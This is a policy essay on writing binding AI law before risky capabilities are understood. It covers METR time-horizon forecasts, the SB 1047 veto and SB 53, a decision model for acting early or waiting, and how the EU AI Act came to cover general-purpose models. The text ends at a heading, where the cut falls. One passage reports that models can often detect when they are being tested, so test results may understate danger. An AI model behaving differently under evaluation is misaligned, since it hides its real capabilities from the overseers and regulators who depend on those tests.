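# Writing binding AI rules before the regulated capabilities have been characterized

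## Why AI law is often written before the facts are known

Binding AI rules are legal duties that a court or public authority can enforce against companies that build or use AI. A company that breaks one may have to pay a fine, withdraw a product or answer a lawsuit. Voluntary commitments and official guidance do not have these consequences by themselves. The European Union adopted the best-known set of binding rules, the AI Act, in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, says that legislators in a large majority of US states introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024.

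Most product law deals with things that scientists already understand fairly well. Legislators who limit lead in paint can rely on an agreed definition of lead, a laboratory test and decades of medical evidence. An AI ability is a *characterized capability* when researchers have defined it, can test for it reliably, and reasonably understand how it leads to harm. Many of the abilities that worry legislators do not meet these conditions. One example is a model's ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It is unclear how much help should count, or whether to compare it with help from a search engine or from a friend with a biology degree. Researchers cannot safely test the whole process, so they test parts of it and infer the rest.

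### How a bill becomes a binding rule

In the EU, the European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, each settle a position and then have to agree on one text. They usually reach it in trilogues, closed meetings where negotiators for all three institutions trade amendments. Parliament and Council then vote on the result. A regulation like the AI Act binds companies directly in every member state, though its duties may start months or years after the vote. The text can change a lot during this process. For example, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, were added only during negotiation.

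A bill becomes US federal law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when both chambers override a veto by a two-thirds vote. State laws follow a similar process, with a governor in the president's place.

Primary legislation, the law a legislature itself passes, seldom contains all the detail. Congress often leaves the detail to an agency, which typically publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final version that courts can strike down. In the EU, the Commission can amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. The EU also uses implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law.

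*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI Act's requirements into three levels. At the first, lawmakers set binding duties in general terms. At the second, Commission acts, which bind, and technical standards, which do not, spell out what those duties mean for particular technologies. At the third, engineers turn that detail into software requirements and tests. Lawmakers can therefore write a duty before they know all the relevant facts and leave the missing detail to be added later at a lower level, provided the primary legislation grants the power to do so.

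### Four kinds of ignorance

The complaint that legislators "lack the facts" covers four separate gaps, and a draft that copes with one of them may fail on another.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an ability exists, or will exist by the time the law applies. Specialists have trouble forecasting this. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research organization that tests AI models and rates them by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March METR estimated a newer model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the seven-week-old forecast much too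 conservative. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models reach up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original median. But METR was by then using new and harder tasks, so we can't tell from this result whether the January forecast or the March reassessment was more accurate.

That confidence interval reflects a different gap in knowledge, which is how to measure an ability that plainly exists. Bommasani and colleagues write of the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Time horizon is among the more carefully built measures, but it is still less reliable at the top of its range. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons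 of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. A legal duty that began at 20 hours, for example, would have depended on those measurements.

Even a perfect test shows only what a model did under test conditions. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on who can use the model, what they want, what else they need and how well the likely targets defend themselves. Bommasani and colleagues think powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, but they note that experts disagree on the probability. A legislator cannot resolve that disagreement by ordering more capability tests, because the disputed factors lie outside the model.

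Legislators may also not know which safeguards to require. Even if they know that a model can find and exploit software flaws, trust the test and accept that criminals would use the model, they may not know whether to require training it to refuse such requests, screening customers or monitoring its output for misuse. A law that requires "appropriate measures" leaves the people who must comply with the same uncertainty. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe developers, companies and auditors struggling to translate the AI Act's abstract requirements into verifiable technical properties. The sector-specific standards meant to help them were still missing when the paper appeared.

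### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to regulate a technology until its effects are known makes it harder to change. The British historian of science David Collingridge explained why in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government can steer it fairly easily but does not know enough about its effects to steer it well. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

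Research alone cannot remove the cause of this early ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, explains that young technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only as people build them into products, deploy them at scale and embed them in social and economic life. So the evidence that a cautious legislature waits for comes largely from the same spread that makes the technology hard to change.

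In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling review Collingridge's work and observe that writers cite him more often than they engage with his arguments. These writers usually leave out his remedy. Collingridge thought decision makers could keep some control even when they must act in ignorance. He advised them to prefer choices they can easily correct and to avoid those that would do great damage if they turned out wrong. For legislators, this means shifting some effort from predicting the technology to making the law easy to amend.

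The Collingridge dilemma fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that knowledge of a technology grows over time and that the technology changes slowly enough for people to study it. But developers now replace their leading models within months, so what regulators learn about one generation may be partly out of date for the next. Meanwhile, the businesses built on these models keep growing. A legislature that waits could therefore lose control without gaining much of the knowledge that waiting was supposed to bring.

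### The pacing problem, with one calculation

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" to describe technology changing faster than law. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule, and courts take years more. As a result, some activities fall under rules written for older technology and others under no rules at all. The problem would remain even if legislators understood each new technology perfectly on the day it appeared, because they would still need time to act.

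METR's data give a rough idea of the difference in speed. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a bill, or the start date of a law already passed, slips by 18 months. If the rate holds, the growth over that delay is

2^(18 / 3.6) = 2^5 = 32.

Five doublings turn a one-hour horizon into 32 hours. They would turn the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 into 864 hours, or about five months of full-time human work.

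How much the time horizon grows in 18 months depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months, which would mean a six-fold change over that period. Smaller errors in the doubling time also matter because they compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long its tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of 10 percent in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the 18-month change anywhere between 23-fold and 47-fold. That range is wide, but even a 23-fold change is fast compared with the pace of a legislature.

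To calculate a model's horizon, METR first determines how long each task takes a human. For most tasks it pays skilled professionals to do the work and times them, and for the others it uses expert estimates or times from quality-assurance tests. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work unattended, and models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

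The 32-fold change does not mean a 32-fold rise in danger, or even in ability, because equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are ten-fold jumps. In a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), a researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper points out that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can take over. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, and the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take people longer to fix.

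The tasks are also a narrow sample. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that a computer can check. The same METR note gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for a general speed-up in AI progress and found it on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have focused their training. A legislator worried about mass persuasion or biological weapons therefore cannot assume that the 3.6-month figure applies to them.

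Danger could also grow faster than the horizon. If a harmful project has one step that no current model can complete, a modest improvement that lets a model complete it could matter more than several earlier doublings of the horizon. The calculation supports only the limited claim that a description of what models can do, even if accurate when negotiators wrote it, may be badly wrong when the law takes effect, but that is enough to inform drafting.

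### Precise rules or open standards

The main choice a drafter has here is how specific to make the text. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual economic account of that choice. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, has its content fixed before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets its content afterwards, when a judge or regulator decides whether a particular driver broke it. (This is different from a technical standard.) Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to investigate in advance. Standards take more work to apply because each person has to work out what the law probably means and each adjudicator has to repeat the inquiry.

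Which is cheaper therefore depends on how often the law applies. If a rule costs R more to write than a standard, but each application of the standard costs c more than an application of the rule, the rule is cheaper overall once the law has applied more than R / c times. To use invented figures, if the research behind a precise rule costs €10 million and the vagueness of a standard adds €500,000 in advice and testing per model, the rule is cheaper once the law has applied to more than 20 models.

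When capabilities are uncharacterized, both terms of that sum favor standards. R may be more than any drafter can pay, since a reliable test can't be bought before someone has invented it. The pacing problem also reduces the number of applications, because only those that occur before the rule goes out of date count. A rule that stays accurate for 18 months has only that long to recover its cost before lawmakers have to pay again.

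Kaplow also noted that people are more likely to follow a rule, when they can easily find out what it requires, than a standard whose meaning emerges only later. A developer who cannot tell what "adequate" testing means may do too little, or may hold back a harmless product. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that legal certainty is the long-term aim, but they argue that some uncertainty, within reasonable bounds, is necessary while regulators and developers work out what the abstract terms should mean in practice. They think fixing the details too early cuts that learning short.

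Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, but AI debates often conflate the two. A single numerical cutoff will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones because it is crude. Lawmakers can reduce these mistakes by writing a more detailed rule, still fixed in advance, though this takes more work. They can also put a standard in the primary legislation and let an agency or the Commission replace it with a rule once reliable tests exist.

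## Deciding whether to bind now, wait, or first require information

A legislature has to decide whether to impose a safety duty yet before a drafter can choose between a precise rule and an open standard. It can bind developers now, wait until researchers know more, or first make developers disclose what they know. California's legislature, for example, passed a binding safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a disclosure law by the senator who wrote the vetoed bill.

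### The veto of SB 1047

The 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and to put safeguards in place. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development. The state Senate passed it 29 to 9. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a "light touch" measure in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

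In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected more to the bill's target than to its timing. He argued that a model's cost and size are poor guides to its danger. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as those the bill covered, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", while large models would face strict standards even when used for basic tasks. Newsom wanted any law to rest on empirical evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. So he was willing to legislate on risks that had already been characterized, but wanted better evidence about the others.

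In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said that catastrophic threats might emerge quickly and called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

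Newsom complained both that the bill went too far and that it did not go far enough. These complaints are compatible, because a crude cutoff can err in both directions, though Wiener also accused him of inconsistency. Wiener's objection about procedure was stronger. He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. A badly chosen trigger is a reason to have no law only if it is too late to rewrite the trigger.

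Evidence from the next nine months gave some support to both men. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that developers now needed less training compute to reach a given level of performance, which supports Newsom's doubts about a cutoff based on training cost. They also reported growing evidence that AI could help novices with biological and other weapons. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

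### The case for binding early

People who want binding rules early argue that some harms are irreversible and that early choices become difficult to change. Bommasani and colleagues endorse no particular bill, but they give the fullest version of both arguments. They quote the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a review by 96 experts, which warns that "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared". In the same passage, the experts warn that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. They call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma".

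Bommasani and colleagues respond that legislators can use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, as well as records of harm that has already happened. They point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. But that prediction rests on physical theory, and AI researchers have no comparable theory for the effects of a new model, so the reliability of this broader evidence depends on the quality of the tests and simulations.

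Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as their example of hardening. Its designers built it for a small community of trusted users, and by the 1970s researchers were warning that most operating systems were very difficult to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, Bommasani and colleagues write, the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

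They also discuss tobacco and fossil fuels, two industries that had strong evidence of harm while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but cigarette packs carried no federal warning until 1966, when a one-line warning was added. The delay was clearly harmful. But in both industries it came after scientists had identified the harm, and even in the internet case, specialists had already described the weakness. None of these cases involved binding rules for a danger that nobody had characterized, so they are a stronger argument for making companies share what they know than for a bill like SB 1047.

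### The case for waiting

Opponents of early rules say that existing law already covers many harms, and that a badly aimed rule does lasting damage. Frazier and Thierer (2025) set out this view in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state laws that single out AI. They listed laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products that already apply to AI, and quoted Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Their argument does not depend on the moratorium, which the Senate dropped by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

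Existing law works best when the harm is familiar, as when a lender uses an algorithm to discriminate. It mostly applies after the harm is done, and it needs a defendant whom the victims can identify and who can afford to pay. It is much weaker against a catastrophe that would cost more than any company owns. Bommasani and colleagues add that when lawmakers leave a gap, oversight tends to pass to the courts, which proceed case by case. A legislature that waits therefore still gets some regulation, shaped by judges.

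Frazier and Thierer also draw on the early internet but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that American internet policy succeeded because lawmakers let online businesses grow without first trying to settle "every hypothetical concern". Both readings can be correct, since online business grew enormously under light regulation while the insecure foundations stayed in place. Anyone who cites the internet in a debate about AI should say which of these outcomes the new law is meant to repeat or avoid.

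Critics of SB 1047 predicted considerable damage, but nobody could test their predictions because Newsom vetoed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have stifled AI innovation and put California's position as its global hub at tremendous risk. Before the veto, Newsom said the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*.

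The claim that legislatures rarely repeal bad rules is harder to assess, and a few examples cannot show how often they do. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, about forty years after it began controlling their fares and routes. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it, but a president can revoke an order alone, whereas repealing a statute usually requires both chambers of Congress and the president. Policies of restraint can also persist. Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998 as a temporary limit on taxing the internet and made it permanent in 2016.

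### Requiring disclosure first

A legislature can also use the law to produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues call this "evidence-generating policy" and recommend public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents after release. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, takes this approach. It requires the largest developers, measured by training compute and revenue, to publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law is binding, but it leaves most decisions about safeguards to the companies.

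Anthropic supported SB 53, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He recalls that by 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or might misbehave on its own, but it could not see what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the real dangers. Disclosure would let the public and scientists watch the risks develop, and legislators could later use what they learned to write a narrower and better rule.

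Requiring information first does little to stop harm in the meantime. It also depends on what the companies' tests can find, and Bommasani and colleagues note that models can often detect when they are being tested, so the results may understate the danger. They also conclude from the history of tobacco that disclosure needs independent checks, because companies can distort the public's understanding even when the evidence is available. Someone must then act on what the companies disclose, and moving from disclosure to a safety duty takes a second law, which faces the same delays as the first.

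By June 2026 Amodei thought the second law was due. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants the government to be able to block models that fail. He would save harsher measures for when AI looks more like nuclear material than like aircraft. His main evidence that the risks have arrived is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic did not need a disclosure law to learn about its own model, so we cannot tell from this example how much SB 53 contributed.

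### American positions in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to slow their capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

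Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably to the September essay. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November essay met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. That concern is a good reason to keep developers from writing and checking their own rules, but not a reason for the legislature to wait.

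President Trump's position is less clear. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). Boak also mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models, so the executive branch was already restricting AI case by case, without a general rule that companies could read in advance. In November Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

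Ten days later he spoke to leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and journalists reported a key word differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "any form of globalist regulation". The second version would mainly reject international controls and would fit better with what he had told CBS. Either way, no frontier AI bill had become federal law by early December.

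### A two-period example

Much of this disagreement is about how likely the danger is and how easily a legislature can correct a mistake. An example with invented numbers separates the two. Suppose a capability is dangerous with probability p. A rule costs society 40 in each period it applies and prevents harm of 100 per period if the capability is dangerous. After the first period, everyone learns whether it is. The totals below compare each choice with never having a rule.

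Start with p = 0.5. A legislature that waits gains nothing in the first period. In the second it passes the rule only if the danger turned out to be real, in which case the rule brings 100 − 40 = 60. Waiting is therefore worth

0.5 × 60 = 30.

Binding now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 in the first period. If the legislature always repeals a needless rule, the second period is worth 30, the same as after waiting, for a total of 40. If it repeals a needless rule only half the time, there is a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that a needless rule stays in force and causes a loss of 40 in the second period. This lowers the expected total by 10, to 30, the same as waiting.

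| Choice | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wait | 30 | 18 |
| Bind now, repeal certain if needless | 40 | 8 |
| Bind now, repeal half the time if needless | 30 | −6 |
| Bind now, no chance of repeal | 20 | −20 |

If the legislature is certain to repeal a needless rule, binding now is better whenever p is above 0.4, the point at which the rule's expected benefit in the first period equals its expected harm. The break-even value of p rises as repeal becomes less likely, to 0.5 if the legislature repeals needless rules half the time and to about 0.57 if it never does. Two legislators who agree on a value of p between 0.4 and 0.57 can therefore reasonably vote in opposite ways if they disagree about how likely their successors are to repeal a needless rule.

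A drafter cannot change p but can often make repeal more likely, for example with a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. At p = 0.3, waiting is better even when repeal is certain, so a sunset clause would not be enough to justify binding now.

### When waiting teaches little or the law comes late

The example assumes that the legislature learns the truth whichever choice it makes. But companies may keep their results private, so a legislature that simply waits could know no more a year later. Suppose waiting reveals the truth only half the time. At p = 0.5, a legislature that has learned nothing will still pass the rule in the second period, for an expected gain of 10. The value of waiting falls from 30 to 20, which is no better than binding now with no chance of repeal. At p = 0.3, it falls from 18 to 9.

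A disclosure law can restore some of that value. If it costs 5 in the first period and always reveals the truth, disclosure first is worth 25 at p = 0.5 and 13 at p = 0.3. At p = 0.3, it beats both uninformed waiting and binding now, even if a needless rule is certain to be repealed. At p = 0.5, binding now is still better if the chance of repealing a needless rule is above one in four. Disclosure is worth most when the legislature is close to undecided. At p = 0.9, the legislature would pass the rule anyway, so the same information would add only 2 to the value of waiting, which is less than it costs. This fits Amodei's change of mind, because the case for stopping at disclosure weakens as the danger seems more likely.

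A legislature can learn less from some binding rules than from waiting. If a rule keeps a model off the market, nobody sees how people would have used it. A rule that works can also look unnecessary, because the harm it prevented never appears in any record. At p = 0.5, a legislature that binds now and learns nothing will keep the rule in both periods and get 20, whereas waiting would have yielded 30 if it revealed the truth. A drafter who wants to bind early should therefore consider adding reporting duties to the safety duties, so the legislature can later tell whether the rule was needed.

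The example also assumes that a legislature that waits can pass a law as soon as it sees the danger. If it manages this only half the time, waiting at p = 0.5 is worth 15, which is less than binding now is worth even with no chance of repeal. Slower AI development, which Amodei wants, would make it more likely that a legislature that waits could still act in time.

People who warn that bad rules survive and people who warn that good rules come late are both describing a legislature that struggles to act. Suppose it has the same chance, r, of repealing a needless rule as of passing a needed one in time. The value of binding now minus the value of waiting is then

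(100p − 40) × (2 − r).

The second factor is always positive, so binding now is better whenever p is above 0.4, no matter how slow the legislature is. The difficulty of repeal favors waiting only if repeal is harder than passing a new law. It might be, because companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep a rule that burdens new rivals, while a visible disaster can push a new law through quickly, though too late to prevent that disaster.

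Finally, the example assumes that the harm from the first period stops when the period ends. If an unregulated first period could also cause a permanent loss L, binding now gains p × L. At p = 0.3, with repeal half the time, waiting was ahead by 24, so binding now is better if L is above 80. A needless rule can also cause permanent losses, for example by driving away a company that never returns, and these count against binding now with probability 1 − p. Wiener and his co-sponsors worried mainly about permanent losses from leaving AI unregulated, and the bill's business critics about those from a needless rule. Neither Newsom, in his veto message, nor Wiener, in his reply, estimated the size of either loss.

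## How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act during negotiation

Technology can change while a legislature is still negotiating rules for it, as happened with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no provisions on general-purpose models. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 gave these models their own chapter, with two levels of obligations and a threshold measured in computing operations. In between, negotiators tried four ways of dealing with the models. Many of their drafts have since become public, so we can compare them clause by clause.

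### A law organized around intended purpose

The Commission borrowed the structure of its proposal from EU product safety law. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants, and required transparency in some other cases. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that high-risk uses made up no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the drafting history. A system's risk category depended on its intended purpose, the use its provider had in mind and described in its instructions and marketing.

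Regulating AI by its intended purpose works well for a product with one use. A company that sells a CV-screening tool knows that customers will use it to rank applicants, so it can check the ranking for bias, choose suitable training data and write instructions for recruiters. OpenAI's GPT-3, available to developers since 2020, could write emails, translate and answer questions, and with a little extra work it could also rank applicants. OpenAI had not chosen any of these as its purpose. Under the proposal, GPT-3 itself was not high-risk, and the strict duties would have fallen on whichever company turned it into a CV screener. That company would have been responsible for the training data and the model, though it had not chosen the data and could not inspect the model.

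In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, the Commission asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" to cooperate with the companies that built on those models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the Commission expected those companies to obtain the information they needed, and that it was thinking mostly of narrow models trained for one task, such as classifying images. General models already existed, so the drafters' mistake was mainly about how the market would use them. They seem to have assumed that such models would remain a minor component of single-purpose products.

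### Slovenia's exclusion, November 2021

The presidency of the Council rotates among member states every six months, and the country that holds it drafts the Council's compromise texts. Slovenia had the job in the second half of 2021. By then some people were already calling for rules on general-purpose AI, the first of them in August of that year, according to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

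Slovenia responded by making the gap explicit in a new Article 52a, under which releasing a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the Act. Anyone who released or used such a system for a purpose that the Act covered, or built it into a product with such a purpose, became its provider, with all of a provider's duties. According to the accompanying recital, which appears in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), general-purpose systems trigger no duties because they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

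In the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), Slovenia defended this as fair because the maker of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether a customer's product complies with the law. That is true, but the customer may have just as little influence over the model. This problem seemed less pressing at the time, perhaps because Slovenia's examples in the recital were image and speech recognition, pattern detection and translation, which companies often buy as components and can test for themselves. A hospital supplier can test a speech recognizer by playing it recordings of patients and counting the errors, but a model that will respond to almost any request is much harder to test.

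Slovenia left the remaining issues for later, including how to divide responsibilities between companies in the AI supply chain, which the same report lists among the issues that needed more work.

### From direct duties to a placeholder, 2022

France took over the presidency and deleted Article 52a less than six months after Slovenia had presented it. The replacement, in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), put duties directly on the providers of general-purpose systems. If a system "may be used" for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, training data, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. France left out the requirement on human oversight, which depends heavily on where and how people use the system.

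To fit these requirements to a product with no intended purpose, France used one sentence providing that every reference to the intended purpose should mean the system's possible use as a high-risk system. While the maker of a CV screener had to manage the risks of screening CVs, the maker of a general model would have had to manage the risks of every high-risk use anyone might make of it, in schools, banks, courts and power grids.

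France softened this by exempting two groups from the new article. The first was small and medium-sized companies. The second was providers that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The maker of a popular general model probably could not have honestly claimed to have no such reason. Depending on how strictly regulators read the article, such a company would have had to meet almost all of its requirements or almost none.

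The Czech presidency, which followed, left it to the Commission to work out the details. Under the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), the requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission adopted an implementing act specifying how, taking technical feasibility into account. The final version, the Council's *General approach* (2022), gave the Commission 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do this. It also expanded the requirements from those France had selected to the full set for high-risk systems, and kept the exception for providers that ruled out high-risk uses.

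The Czech presidency argued that delegation would let the Commission base its act on a consultation and a "detailed impact assessment", and that member states would keep the final say because their representatives vote on implementing acts. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, delegation also avoided a clash between governments that increasingly disagreed. Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, objected that the legislature was leaving the central question to an administrative body despite the possible consequences for companies.

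Member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's text on November 18, 2022, and sent it to their ministers without changes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and the ministers adopted the text on December 6. The Council therefore entered the negotiations with a position its members had settled before ChatGPT came out.

### Parliament's foundation-model duties, June 2023

Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023, later than the Council, and benefited from the delay. By then ChatGPT had passed 100 million users, and OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, with a document describing the model's risks, including false statements, disinformation, help with weapons, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors". Members of Parliament therefore knew far more than the Council had about how people used these models and what worried OpenAI, but no one yet knew how to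 measure most of those risks.

Parliament's main change was to move the duty from the system to the model. The model is the trained program, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot. Parliament's new Article 28b covered "foundation models", researchers' term for large models trained on broad data, whether or not anyone used them for a high-risk purpose. Developers would have had to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document any risks they could not remove. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have had to disclose that the output came from AI, design the models not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

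Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe Parliament's reasoning, drawing on an account by Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament. Parliament wanted developers to deal with problems such as language bias before the model reached the companies that build on it, so that one correction could benefit every downstream product.

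Parliament assumed that one set of duties could suit every foundation model, from a university's research model to GPT-4. It also assumed that developers could foresee the risks of a technology whose abilities had repeatedly surprised them. It placed the new duties in the part of the Act on high-risk uses, although they applied regardless of use, and this created inconsistencies that negotiators would have to resolve later.

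### The dispute of November 2023

The Council and Parliament now had incompatible positions. The Council wanted to regulate systems that might serve a high-risk purpose and let the Commission define the duties later, whereas Parliament wanted to regulate models and write the duties into the law. Both sides were in a hurry because a new Parliament would be elected in June 2024. Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline for a deal at about February.

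The political trilogues began on the day of Parliament's vote, but the negotiators took up the less controversial matters first. Before the fourth trilogue, on October 24, the Council of the EU had a description of possible compromises on foundation models but no draft articles. At that meeting Parliament gave up its plan for uniform duties, and the two sides came close to agreeing on tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on November 5.

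The Council and Parliament still disagreed about who should decide which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to define them within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament thought the choice was too important to delegate and wanted the criteria in the Act.

On November 9, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments then proposed in a joint paper that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change of course to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, which feared that strict rules would leave them further behind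 their American and Chinese competitors.

The opponents also objected on principle. The Act regulated AI according to the risk of each use, and they considered separate duties for models, whatever their use, to be "regulation within regulation". Their argument was consistent with the 2021 proposal, but it did not address harm from uses that no provider intends or declares, such as writing malicious code with a chatbot.

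The argument about competition was weaker than it looked, because a tier for the most powerful models would mainly have burdened the leading American companies, which had far more computing power than Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The two European companies had more reason to worry about the lower tier, and about the upper one if they caught up.

On November 19 the Commission proposed a compromise. It kept the tiers but dropped the term "foundation model", and from then on the drafts referred to "general-purpose AI models" and the systems built on them. Developers would document their models on "model cards", and those whose models posed a systemic risk, measured at first by training compute, would have further duties. Companies could use codes of practice to show that they complied. The text did not mention sanctions.

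### Two drafts in eight days

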